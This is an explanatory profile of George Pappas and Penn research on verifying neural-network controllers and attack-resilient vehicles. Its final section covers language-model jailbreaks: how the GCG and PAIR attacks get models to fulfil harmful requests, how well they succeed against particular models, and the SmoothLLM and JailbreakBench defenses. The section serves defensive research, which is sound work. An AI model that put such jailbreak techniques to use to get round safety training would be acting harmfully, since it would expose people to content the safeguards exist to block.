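# George J. Pappas and Penn's research on assured autonomy and safe AI

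## George Pappas, the PRECISE Center and the problem of assurance

George J. Pappas is a control theorist and roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). Control theory is the mathematics of steering a physical process by repeatedly measuring and correcting it, as cruise control does with a car's speed. Pappas studies how to guarantee the safety of computer-controlled machines such as drones, cars and medical devices, and increasingly of machines whose software contains neural networks. With the Penn machine learning researchers Hamed Hassani, Eric Wong and Edgar Dobriban, he has also written about attacks that make language models produce harmful text, an unusual subject for a control theorist.

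Within control theory, he specializes in hybrid systems, which combine continuous physics with the discrete steps of a computer. A car's speed changes smoothly while its software jumps from a cruising mode to a braking mode, and a proof that the car is safe has to handle both. His group's methods have helped coordinate fleets of unmanned aircraft and analyze the safety of medical devices, according to *George Pappas*, a profile by Penn's GRASP robotics lab. The PRECISE Center's *News* reported that the National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2024 for work on safety-critical systems of this kind, including self-driving cars.

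*Two Penn Engineers Named AAAS Fellows* (Magubane, 2026) lists Pappas as the UPS Foundation Professor in the Department of Electrical and Systems Engineering, with secondary appointments in computer science and in mechanical engineering. It also lists him as the engineering school's associate dean for research and innovation and director of the Raj and Neera Singh Program in Artificial Intelligence. Penn Engineering's *The Raj and Neera Singh Program in Artificial Intelligence* describes that last role more narrowly, with Pappas as director of the bachelor's degree and Chris Callison-Burch as director of the online master's. Older profiles call Pappas department chair, but Penn Engineering's *Faculty Directory* now lists another professor in that post.

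### The PRECISE Center

Penn set up the Penn Research in Embedded Computing and Integrated Systems Engineering (PRECISE) Center in September 2008. Insup Lee, a computer scientist, co-founded the center and directs it, according to Penn Engineering's *Insup Lee*. Lee writes in *Welcome to PRECISE!* that its purpose is to bring together computer scientists and electrical and systems engineers to study how machines interact with the physical world through their computers. His research focuses on life-critical devices and on checking that software behaves correctly while it runs.

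By its fifteenth year the center had received over $60 million in outside grants, or about $4 million a year. Penn Engineering's *The PRECISE Center Turns 15* (2023) lists the US Departments of Defense, Transportation and Energy, the National Science Foundation, and industry as the sources. The funding figures are not broken down by researcher, so they don't show Pappas's own funding. In an average year the center supported more than 40 doctoral students and 12 postdoctoral fellows. Its researchers built CHARON, a tool for modeling and verifying hybrid systems, and Verisig, which checks the safety of neural networks that control machines.

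Pappas is a faculty member of the PRECISE Center. A center brochure lists him among its ten "pioneers," but the list includes people who arrived after 2008, so it is not a list of founders. The clearest description is in the IEEE Control Systems Society's *George J. Pappas*, which in one sentence calls him "a member and former director" of the GRASP Lab but only a member of PRECISE. He worked on the center's defense projects, wrote papers with Lee, and gave a talk called "Safe Autonomy in the Wild" at its 2019 industry day.

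In the 2023 anniversary article, Vijay Kumar, the dean of the engineering school, contrasted the fashion for language models with PRECISE's focus on safety-critical systems such as medical devices and autonomous machines. Pappas's publications on AI safety may therefore not all be part of the center's program.

### A car that brakes for pedestrians

In the vocabulary of this research, a car that automatically brakes for pedestrians is a cyber-physical system, meaning a physical machine or process controlled by software. A camera sends images to a neural network, the network outputs whether a person is in the road, and a control program decides when to brake. The network is called a learning-enabled component because its behavior comes from training data, whereas an engineer wrote the braking program's rules.

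Suppose the car travels at 10 meters per second (36 kilometers per hour), takes half a second to react, and then slows by 5 meters per second every second. It covers 5 meters while reacting. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), here another 10 meters, so the car needs 15 meters to stop. Engineers can then specify that the car must stop in time if a pedestrian stands more than 15 meters ahead. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the car meets this specification for every allowed input, not just the cases tried in test drives. The allowed inputs here are every speed up to 10 meters per second and every distance beyond 15 meters.

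The proof is about the model, however, and the model may not match the road. On a wet surface where the car loses only 2 meters per second of speed every second, the same stop takes 30 meters. The proof is still correct but no longer applies to this car. Engineers therefore add a run-time monitor, software that checks during operation whether the assumptions behind the safety argument still hold. A monitor that measured the weaker grip could cut the speed to 6.8 meters per second, so that the car again stops within 15 meters. Assurance is the combined evidence and argument that a system will meet its stated safety requirements, and proofs, tests and monitors all contribute to it.

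The neural network fits this scheme badly because no formula specifies which arrays of pixels show a person, whereas braking follows a physical law. An engineer can prove what the car does once the network has detected a pedestrian, but has no comparable way to prove that the network will detect one. One response is to add a monitor that checks for conditions unlike the training data. Vivian Lin, Lee and colleagues proposed such a monitor, with formal safety guarantees, in a paper that the PRECISE Center announced in 2025; Pappas was not an author. Another response is to prove properties of the network itself, which Penn researchers attempted in Assured Autonomy, a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

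### Vehicles under attack

A safety argument can also fail because somebody attacks the vehicle. An earlier DARPA project, Synthesis of Platform-aware Attack-Resilient Control Systems (SPARCS), addressed this problem as part of the agency's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS). According to Penn Engineering's *SPARCS*, the researchers wanted ground vehicles that could withstand attacks on their sensors, motors, networks and computers. The PRECISE Center's *Synthesis of Platform-Aware Attack-Resilient Control Systems* lists six members: Lee, Rajeev Alur, Oleg Sokolsky, Rahul Mangharam, Pappas and James Weimer.

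Four of them, with Miroslav Pajic and Nicola Bezzo, described the design of an attack-resilient cruise control for an autonomous vehicle in *Design and Implementation of Attack-Resilient Cyberphysical Systems* (Pajic, Weimer et al., 2017). The paper starts from the fact that an attacker doesn't need to break into the car's computer. Earlier researchers had fooled satellite navigation and antilock brakes by feeding a false physical signal to a sensor from outside. Encrypting the car's internal network doesn't help against this, because the reading is already false when it enters the network, so the defense has to be in the control algorithm.

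Suppose a car with three speed sensors is traveling at 10 meters per second, and an attacker makes one sensor report 4. If the software averages the three readings, it gets 8 and plans to stop in 10.4 meters, when the car needs 15. The method that Pajic and colleagues built on looks instead for the speed that requires the fewest sensors to be wrong. A speed of 10 would mean one sensor is wrong, 4 would mean two are, and 8 would mean all three are. The software therefore chooses 10 and the car brakes on time, even though no one knew beforehand which sensor was corrupt.

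The general version handles sensors that measure different things at different moments. In the model, the state x of the vehicle (its position and speed, for instance) and the sensor readings y develop as

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + vₖ and yₖ = Cxₖ + wₖ + eₖ.

Here u is the command to the motor and brakes, the matrices A, B and C describe the physics and the sensors, v and w are noise, and e is what the attacker adds. The entries of e are always zero for sensors the attacker has not reached. In the noise-free case, the software uses the last several readings to find the starting state that leaves the fewest sensors with any unexplained deviation. If any method can recover the true state from those readings, this one can.

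Such a vehicle can tolerate q corrupted sensors exactly when the sensors left after removing any 2q still determine its state. The factor of two arises because the same readings may have two explanations, each with a different set of q corrupted sensors. The sensors outside both sets are consistent with both explanations, so if they determine the state, both explanations must give the same state. With three identical speed sensors, any two can be removed and the third still gives the speed, so q is 1. With two sensors, q is 0, because a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which reading is correct. If an attacker corrupts two of the three sensors and makes both report 4, the method will return 4 with no warning that it is wrong.

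The 2017 article accounted for the fact that real sensors never agree perfectly, partly because their clocks drift. Two sensors that sample 20 milliseconds apart during hard braking will differ by 0.1 meters per second with no attacker present, and an attacker can hide within discrepancies of that size. Pajic and colleagues proved that the damage from such hidden attacks has a limit, which grows only in proportion to the noise and modeling errors. Designers can then work backward from the control performance they need to the timing precision that the car's operating system must deliver. The guarantee assumes bounded noise and covers only knowledge of the car's state. An attacker who controls the brakes can still take over a car whose software knows its speed precisely.

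All of this assumes that the control program runs as written. The second half of SPARCS addressed that assumption. To prevent an attacker from injecting malicious code into the controller, the researchers generated its code with a procedure they embedded in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Pajic and colleagues then combined the parts into an assurance case, a structured argument that covered the mathematical model, the physical environment and the software.

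### From 97 percent to one in a billion

The cruise control was easier to assure than a pedestrian detector because its designers had equations for the car and could quantify how wrong those equations might be. Pappas addressed the harder case as chair of the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on learned components in machines that can physically hurt people. The other ten members came from universities and from organizations such as IBM and Microsoft Research, according to the National Academies' biographies.

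*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, an interview-based article by Frueh (2025), quotes Pappas as saying that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, whereas in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹", or one in a billion. Over a million decisions, 95 percent accuracy means 50,000 errors and 97 percent means 30,000. At one in a billion, a thousand such runs would produce one error on average. If the car's network classifies ten images a second, it makes a million decisions in about 28 hours of driving. With 97 percent accuracy it would make an error about every three seconds, and with an error rate of one in a billion, about once in three years of nonstop driving.

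These figures overstate the number of accidents by a wide margin. Many misclassifications are harmless, and the network may detect a pedestrian in one image after missing them in the previous one. The committee also doesn't say whether its 10⁻⁹ target is a rate per hour or per decision. Its 97.0 percent figure is a 2019 system's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and doesn't measure pedestrian detection specifically. Still, the gap is too large for these caveats to close. Even a network with 99.9 percent accuracy would make 1,000 errors in the same million decisions.

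The committee concludes that existing machine learning methods cannot bridge the gap alone, so engineers must build systems that are safer than their learned parts. One way to do this is redundancy, the remedy in SPARCS. If six detectors each independently missed 3 percent of pedestrians, all six would miss the same person less than once in a billion cases. But six cameras in the same fog do not fail independently, and a car that brakes whenever any one detector fires will brake for many false alarms. The committee therefore suggests using different kinds of sensor, such as radar and laser ranging, which can work when a camera fails. It also suggests networks that can reliably quantify their own uncertainty, so that the car can slow down when it is high.

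The report contains findings and a research agenda and makes no formal recommendations. The committee found that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, and that combining them will take a new engineering discipline. It traced the shortfall of current components to statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and called for components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the conditions for which they are meant. The agenda asks for several things:

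- tools to specify what training data a component needs, since the training examples are in effect its only specification
- better ways to represent and calibrate uncertainty, and to detect when a network has learned a spurious correlation
- verification methods that scale to larger networks
- metrics and guardrails for particular tasks, because general performance scores are not enough to judge safety

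On public policy, the committee found a need for new standards, regulations and testing methods. It also wanted independent bodies to analyze incidents, including near misses.

Pappas told Frueh that every use of machine learning in a safety-critical setting needs "safety filters, guardrails", so that a car that misclassifies someone still does not hit them. He called this the most immediate challenge. He also said that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the performance they want, while machine learning researchers try to build a model that generalizes to every environment. A safety engineer might, for example, approve the braking car only for one mapped route, in daylight and at low speed.

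Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher on the committee, described the contrast to Frueh in terms of average-case and worst-case accuracy. A detector that is right 97.4 percent of the time on ordinary images and 57 percent of the time on the one image in a hundred taken at night in the rain would still average 97.0 percent. That average doesn't show how poorly the detector performs in the conditions where a driver most needs help. Restricting the domain would keep the car off the road on those nights, but it would also make the car less useful.

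The committee limited "safety" to physical harm to people, property and the environment. It did not focus on purely digital systems such as chatbots, though it acknowledged that their failure or misuse can also do harm. It did consider large language models as possible parts of physical machines, and judged that they currently fall short of safety standards, in part because people can deliberately manipulate them.

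## Verifying neural networks under DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

DARPA's HACMS program had dealt with hacked vehicles. In August 2017 the agency announced Assured Autonomy, a program for vehicles whose software learns from data. Existing safety standards assumed that a system stops changing once it enters service. The alternative was to show in trials that an autonomous vehicle has no more accidents than a human driver, which DARPA (2017) expected to take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. For example, engineers need about three million trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that failures occur less than once in a million trials. Simulations reduce the number of physical trials but give little confidence about rare disasters.

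DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes the program's goal as "continual assurance." Engineers would provisionally assure safety at design time, then monitor and update that assurance during operation as the vehicle and its surroundings changed.

Penn's project also combined proofs that a vehicle is safe under stated assumptions with run-time monitors that check those assumptions. Penn's *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists Lee as principal investigator and Pappas as one of six Penn faculty members. Of the others, Lee, Alur, Sokolsky and Weimer had worked with him on SPARCS, and the sixth was the control theorist Manfred Morari. Nicola Bezzo took part from the University of Virginia.

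Pappas is an author on the papers about proofs: those on the verification tool Verisig and its successor, a study of a racing car, and two that describe neural networks using quadratic constraints. The project also produced monitors for shifts in the data, a language for specifying what a robot should learn, and assurance cases that take in new evidence during operation. Penn's project page does not credit these parts to individual researchers.

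### Verisig

Whether a steering command is safe depends on where the car is and what it will do next. A proof that a neural network steers safely therefore has to analyze the network and the car together. Existing tools for networks could not handle the nonlinear equations that describe most vehicles. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) solved this problem by turning the network into differential equations as well, so that a tool built for vehicles could analyze both.

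A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. In the networks that Verisig handles, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to a number x and outputs σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid (or a close relative of it). The slope of this curve is σ(1 − σ), so the neuron can be described as a small physical process. Verisig introduces an artificial time t and the function g(t) = σ(tx), which starts at 1/2 and obeys

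dg/dt = x · g · (1 − g).

At t = 1, g equals σ(x) exactly. If x is 2, for instance, g rises from 0.5 to 0.88, which is the neuron's output. The rest of the method has three steps:

1. Each layer becomes one mode of a hybrid system, just as cruising and braking are modes of a car. All the neurons in the layer evolve from t = 0 to t = 1. The system then jumps to the next mode, resets the clock, and uses the results as inputs to the next layer.
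2. Verisig joins this system to a hybrid model of the vehicle. The network's output becomes the control command, the vehicle moves for a moment, and its new state goes back into the network.
3. A tool called Flow* performs reachability analysis. It computes a set that contains every state the combined system can enter from a given range of starting states. If the set contains no unsafe state, the modeled vehicle is safe.

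The rewriting is exact, but Flow* makes its sets somewhat too large so that they include every reachable state. If a set includes an unsafe state, the vehicle may not actually be able to reach it. The excess tends to grow with simulated time. Ivanov and colleagues therefore divided the range of starting states into narrow slices and verified each separately.

Their first test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car too weak to climb a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Researchers usually consider it solved when a controller averages at least 90 over 100 trials, but an average could easily hide a lower score from some starting positions. Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that a network with two hidden layers (the layers before the output) of 16 neurons each would score at least 90 from every starting position. They proved this for 12 of 13 slices of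 the starting range, taking 8 to 24 minutes per slice. In the remaining slice, they found a starting position from which the car scored only 88.

The second test was a simulated quadrotor drone controlled by a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. From any start in a square 10 centimeters wide, the drone stayed within 32 centimeters of its planned path, close enough to miss the obstacles. Verisig checked the square in 16 slices, which took between 11 and 59 minutes each. The researchers also timed Verisig on networks alone, with up to ten layers and 128 neurons per layer. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of layers, while that of a rival method based on integer programming grew exponentially.

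### A racing car in a hallway

In both tests the network received the vehicle's position and speed directly. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tried a harder case, a small-scale racing car that steers by LiDAR. This laser scanner measures the distance to the walls along as many as 1,081 rays. The car drove for seven seconds through a hallway with a right-angle turn, at up to 2.4 meters per second. The researchers wanted to prove that it never came within 30 centimeters of a wall.

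The proof needed a formula for what the scanner measures from every position, and one was available because the hallway had straight walls and square corners. The rays were the main obstacle. When the car's position is slightly uncertain, a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, and Verisig has to follow both possibilities. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Verisig verified seven of 12 controllers that used 21 rays. With 41 rays, it verified one controller, except for two of 100 slices that were still unfinished after 24 hours. With 61 rays, it verified none.

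The neural network took only about a tenth of the computing time, and the model of the car and scanner took the rest. A faster method for networks alone would therefore have helped little. A camera would be even harder to handle than the scanner, because it supplies many more numbers and no comparably simple formula gives the pixels it will record from each position. Convolutional networks, the type best suited to images, were also too large for the tool.

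The researchers then tested the 12 controllers that used 21 rays in a real hallway of the same dimensions, running each ten times. A shiny surface can deflect a laser ray, so the scanner registers open space where there is a wall. The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs with most reflective surfaces covered, but in only 76 in the unmodified hallway. There, one verified controller avoided the walls in none of its ten runs, and another in two. Their proofs were still correct, but assumed that every ray measures the true distance.

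In the covered hallway, the seven verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91 percent), and the five without a proof were safe in 45 of 50 (90 percent). These rates don't contradict the proofs, because a controller without a proof may still be safe. But with rates this close, the results support a weaker claim than Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving when the hallway matched the model.

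The difficulty of the proof was a better guide to how a controller performed. The two verified controllers that did badly in the unmodified hallway had required slices 2 millimeters wide. The other five needed only 5-millimeter slices, and each was safe in nine of ten runs. This suggests that controllers that are hard to verify are also sensitive to bad readings, but the two groups were trained with different algorithms, which could also explain the difference.

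Simulations with five missing rays reproduced the crashes, but the researchers could not train a controller that coped with the missing rays. Later papers tried to make the model more realistic. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) added random noise to each of the 21 rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) used real scans with reflected rays and treated the reflections as adversarial noise. It covered only networks that use a single image, which cannot show how fast a vehicle is moving, and left networks that use several images at once for future work.

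Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues reduced the running time in *Verisig 2.0*. The new tool represents each set by a polynomial plus a margin of error, and rotates the set before each layer. Rotation helps because the tool encloses its sets in boxes, and a thin diagonal set needs a much larger upright box than it would if it were turned upright first. For one 5-millimeter slice of the racing-car problem, which still used only 21 rays, Verisig 2.0 took 57 minutes, compared with more than 14 hours for the original. It also verified a Mountain Car controller with two layers of 200 neurons, which the original could not.

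A journal article by Pappas and five colleagues on verifying such controllers won a best paper award (PRECISE, 2022). By then other tools were competing with Verisig. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) reported the first successful analysis of every benchmark problem from an annual competition in this field. *POLAR-Express* (2023) reported the fastest verification and the tightest sets in a comparison with six other tools.

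### The undersea trial

The program's 18-month first phase ended with demonstrations on aircraft, land vehicles and an undersea vehicle. Teams from Vanderbilt University and Penn worked with Northrop Grumman on the undersea vehicle, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). The vehicle had to inspect seafloor infrastructure without a map of the area. With a learned component, it needed only basic guidance and did in one mission what would normally take several. DARPA called the savings in time and energy significant but gave no figures.

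Vanderbilt developed ALC, a set of tools for designing, training and verifying learned components. DARPA did not specify what Penn built, so the trial is not evidence for Verisig or any other Penn method. The benefits DARPA reported from it were mostly about efficiency. The account of the aircraft trial, which the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT conducted with Boeing, is more specific about safety. When something obscured the camera's view, the assurance software detected the problem and stopped the plane. Sandeep Neema, the program manager, said important work remained before any of these technologies would be ready for real-world use.

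### Replacing neurons with quadratic constraints

Verisig works for sigmoids and similar smooth curves, but many networks instead use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) presented a method that covers both kinds of function and bounds how large a network's output can get when its input stays within a given range. Assured Autonomy and the National Science Foundation funded the work.

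The method, which comes from control theory, replaces each neuron's function with quadratic facts that the function always satisfies. Consider a single neuron y = max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1. How large can y − x/2 get? Since y is always either 0 or x, it satisfies y² = xy. The range of x means that x² is at most 1. Together these facts give

(y − x/2)² = y² − xy + x²/4 = x²/4 ≤ 1/4,

so y − x/2 never exceeds 1/2. It equals 1/2 when x is 1, so no lower bound is possible.

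A computer can find such a proof by choosing a weight for each fact. Here the weights are 1 and 1/4:

1/2 − (y − x/2) = (y − x/2 − 1/2)² + 1 · (xy − y²) + 1/4 · (1 − x²).

On the right, the square cannot be negative, the second term is zero, and the third is at least zero because x² is at most 1. The left side is therefore at least zero, which proves the bound. A whole network has such facts for every neuron, along with facts that link pairs of neurons. The computer finds the weights by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard methods solve efficiently. The resulting bound always holds, but it can be too high because the method is limited to proofs of this form.

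Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas compared their bounds with the exact maximum and with linear programming, a faster and cruder method. They used 100 random ReLU networks of each depth, with ten inputs that could each vary by 0.2 in either direction. The averages were:

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | Quadratic constraints | Linear programming | Time for quadratic constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.8 seconds |
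| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 | 8 seconds |
| 3 | not computed | 11.08 | 50.60 | 34 seconds |
| 4 | not computed | 47.74 | 368.65 | 79 seconds |
| 5 | not computed | 218.8 | 3,004.9 | 165 seconds |

The new bound was about 5 percent too high for one hidden layer and 24 percent too high for two. For deeper networks it was far better than the linear bound, but its error is unknown without the exact maximum. The amount of computation also rises quickly with network size, because the number of pairs of neurons grows with the square of the number of neurons. Linking every pair was impractical even for medium-sized networks, but most of the links did not improve the bound.

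The same idea can bound a network's Lipschitz constant, its greatest sensitivity to changes in the input. If the constant is 10, a change of size 0.1 in the input can change the output by at most 1. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey, Hassani, Morari and Pappas, 2019) computes such a bound with a method called LipSDP, which compares two inputs to the same network. The output of a ReLU or sigmoid neuron never falls when its input rises, and never rises by more than the input does. This gives a quadratic constraint on the differences between the two runs, and a semidefinite program combines these constraints into a bound for the whole network. If a classifier's top score leads the next by 2 and its Lipschitz constant is at most 10, no change to the input smaller than about 0.14 can alter its answer. For a pedestrian detector,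 that would guarantee a stable answer under small changes to the image, but not a correct one.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues handled a network with 50,000 hidden neurons by splitting its 500 layers into groups of five and multiplying the groups' bounds. This took about 12 minutes, or 4 with a less accurate variant. However, multiplying the bounds compounds their errors. If each of the 100 bounds were 5 percent too high, the final figure would be about 130 times too high.

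Other researchers used the method in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) to train networks that are less sensitive to changes in their inputs. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) used the many zeros in the underlying matrices to compute the same bounds more efficiently.

Even with such improvements, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that LipSDP had severe problems with the deep and wide networks used in practice. Multiplying together a simple bound for each layer takes much less computation and can handle larger networks, but gives looser results. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a July 2026 review, still presents LipSDP as the semidefinite approach to the problem.

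## Work with Penn's machine learning groups on language model jailbreaks

Hamed Hassani and Alexander Robey, who co-wrote the 2019 LipSDP paper with Pappas, later worked with him on language models. Hassani, an associate professor in Pappas's department, studies the theory of machine learning, including how much ordinary accuracy a network must give up to withstand tampered inputs. He analyzed this trade-off with the statistician Edgar Dobriban and with Robey, whom he and Pappas jointly supervised as a doctoral student. Eric Wong, an assistant professor of computer science, works on networks that provably resist tampered inputs. He published an early method in 2017 with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, and both later sat on Robey's doctoral committee.

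Robey's (2024) dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, brought together much of this joint research. It covers tiny changes to images, then changes in conditions such as the weather, and finally jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do something harmful it was trained to refuse.

### From image classifiers to language models

An attacker can often fool an image classifier by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which chooses the network's weights w to solve

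min over w of the average of [ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; w) ].

x is an image, y is its correct label, ℓ measures the network's error, and δ is a small change to the pixels. The inner maximum finds the change to each image that increases the error most, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

Snow and darkness alter an image far more than a small δ can. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, therefore replaced x + δ with G(x, δ), where G is a second network that redraws the image in different weather or light. In one test, the classifier learned from labeled images of traffic signs without snow, while G learned what snow looks like from unlabeled images. Accuracy on snowy signs was 52 percent with ordinary training, 53 percent with adversarial training, and 72 to 75 percent with the new methods. The new methods have no guarantee, because nothing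 ensures that G draws snow realistically.

Finding a jailbreak is also a search for the worst input, among all possible prompts. Unlike a tampered image, which can spoil any classification, a jailbreak matters only when somebody asks for something harmful. There is also no single correct answer to compare with a language model's output, so researchers need a human or automatic judge to decide whether a response is harmful.

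The Penn researchers released two papers on jailbreaks within a week of each other in October 2023. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) used an automated test called PAIR to show that the leading chatbots then could be jailbroken. The other proposed a defense.

### SmoothLLM

A few months earlier, Kolter and three co-authors had published GCG, an automatic attack that adds a string of nonsense characters to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, observed that these strings are fragile. Changing a few characters usually stops the attack, while the request itself remains readable. Their defense works as follows:

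1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, replace a percentage q of the characters, at random positions, with random characters.
3. Query the model on every copy, and let a judge decide whether each response is a jailbreak.
4. Return a randomly chosen response from the majority.

SmoothLLM is based on randomized smoothing, a method for image classifiers that adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. SmoothLLM needs no retraining and no access to a model's weights, so it also works with commercial models.

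Suppose there are five copies, and the attack succeeds on each one independently with probability p. The majority fails if the attack succeeds on three or more copies, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If p is 0.2, the majority fails about 5.8 percent of the time. If p is 0.6, it fails about 68 percent of the time, which is worse than using a single scrambled copy. Adding copies strengthens both effects. With eleven, the majority fails about 1.2 percent of the time when p is 0.2 and about 75 percent when p is 0.6. Voting helps only when scrambling defeats the attack more than half the time.

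The paper's formal guarantee assumes that the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the nonsense string have changed, whichever characters they are. p can then be calculated from the chance that at least k random changes land in the string. In the tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the string. Changing 5 percent of the prompt means changing eight characters. The attack then still works in about 1 percent of copies if k is 2, 49 percent if k is 5, and 99 percent if k is 8. When k is 8, changing 10 percent of the prompt instead lowers the figure to 21 percent, and a vote among five copies then fails about 6 percent of the time.

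These figures use the standard formula for such counts because the paper's formula contains a mistake. If a four-character prompt ends in a two-character string, a single random change has a 1/2 chance of hitting the string, but the paper's formula gives 1/4.

Robey and colleagues call their assumption a simplification. Some characters probably matter more than others, and nobody knows k for a new attack. The guarantee also depends on the judge being correct, and it doesn't cover attacks written in ordinary sentences, which remain readable despite a few typing errors.

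#### Results on the models of 2023

The attack success rate is the share of tested harmful requests that a model carries out under a given attack. Without a defense, GCG reached 98 percent on Vicuna and about 51 percent on Llama 2, two models with public weights. SmoothLLM with more than six copies brought both rates below 1 percent. Strings made for Vicuna also worked on commercial models, with success rates of 29 percent on GPT-3.5, 25 percent on PaLM 2, 6 percent on GPT-4 and under 2 percent on two versions of Claude, and SmoothLLM reduced these to below 1 percent as well. However, the researchers tried many combinations of N and q on the commercial models and plotted the best, which makes the defense look somewhat better than it would with settings fixed in advance.

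PAIR writes its attacks in ordinary language, and SmoothLLM was much less effective against them. The 2024 revision of the paper compares the two attacks on 100 harmful requests, using ten copies and changing 5 percent of the characters:

| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 82% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
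| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

A filter that rejects improbable text stopped GCG as well as SmoothLLM, the Penn method, did. PAIR attacks succeeded on average 36 percent of the time against the filter and 21 percent against SmoothLLM, so SmoothLLM's advantage was against attacks it was not designed to stop.

A more demanding test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with the defense in mind. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM's random changes and vote don't provide, so Robey and colleagues attacked a simplified substitute and tried the resulting strings on the real defense. These strings worked no better than ordinary GCG strings. This is only weak evidence of security, since a different adaptive attack might succeed. A year later, in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Zachary Ravichandran, Vijay Kumar, Hassani and Pappas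 acknowledged that chatbot defenses, including SmoothLLM, are susceptible to adaptive attacks.

#### What the defense costs

Using ten copies requires ten queries to the model instead of one. On Vicuna, a response took 4.2 seconds with ten copies and 3.7 seconds with two, so the extra copies mostly add computation rather than waiting time. Producing one GCG string took about 256,000 queries and at least 90 minutes. Even two copies cut GCG's success rate from 98 to 14 percent on Vicuna and from 52 to 3 percent on Llama 2.

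The loss of answer quality is more serious. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two possible answers per question, Llama 2 scored 76.7 percent without the defense and 64.3 percent with 20 copies and 5 percent of the characters changed. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. When the changed characters formed one continuous block, it scored 70.3 percent. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four possible answers per question, Llama 2 fell from 33.8 to 24.8 percent, which is no better than guessing. The paper calls the loss "modest, yet non-negligible," which is too mild for these settings.

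Robey and colleagues also reported a variant that avoids the drop in score on an instruction-following test. In this variant, the model answers the original prompt unless the attack succeeds on every scrambled copy. This rule, as printed, cannot protect the model, because if scrambling defeats the attack on even one copy, the model answers the original prompt, where the attack still works. The low attack success rates reported for the variant must therefore come from a different rule.

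*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), by Robey, Pappas, Hassani, Wong and others, replaced random character changes with rewrites that preserve a prompt's meaning, such as paraphrases. In tests with three models and three attacks, the method achieved a better balance between resisting attacks and following ordinary instructions than the other defenses.

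### Why jailbreaks needed a common measure

These papers give very different figures for the same attack. GCG's success rate on undefended Vicuna is 98 percent in one SmoothLLM experiment, 58 percent in another and 56 percent in the PAIR paper. The experiments used different requests and different judges. GCG's original judge looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any response without one as a jailbreak. When SmoothLLM scrambled a prompt too heavily, the model sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and this judge counted that harmless reply as a jailbreak.

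Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, set out to make such results comparable. Their benchmark standardizes:

- **Requests:** 100 harmful requests in ten categories, 55 of them new, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic
- **Model settings:** the same system prompts and response length for every test, and no randomness in the model's choice of words
- **Judging:** one judge, Llama 3 70B, with a fixed set of instructions
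- **Records:** a public archive of the prompts and responses behind each result, and a leaderboard

To choose the judge, the researchers compared the verdicts of six candidates with the majority opinion of three experts on 300 examples. The phrase-matching judge agreed with the experts 56 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 64 percent of the harmless examples. Llama 3 70B agreed 91 percent of the time. GPT-4 was about as good, but its developer could change it at any time, which would make old results impossible to reproduce.

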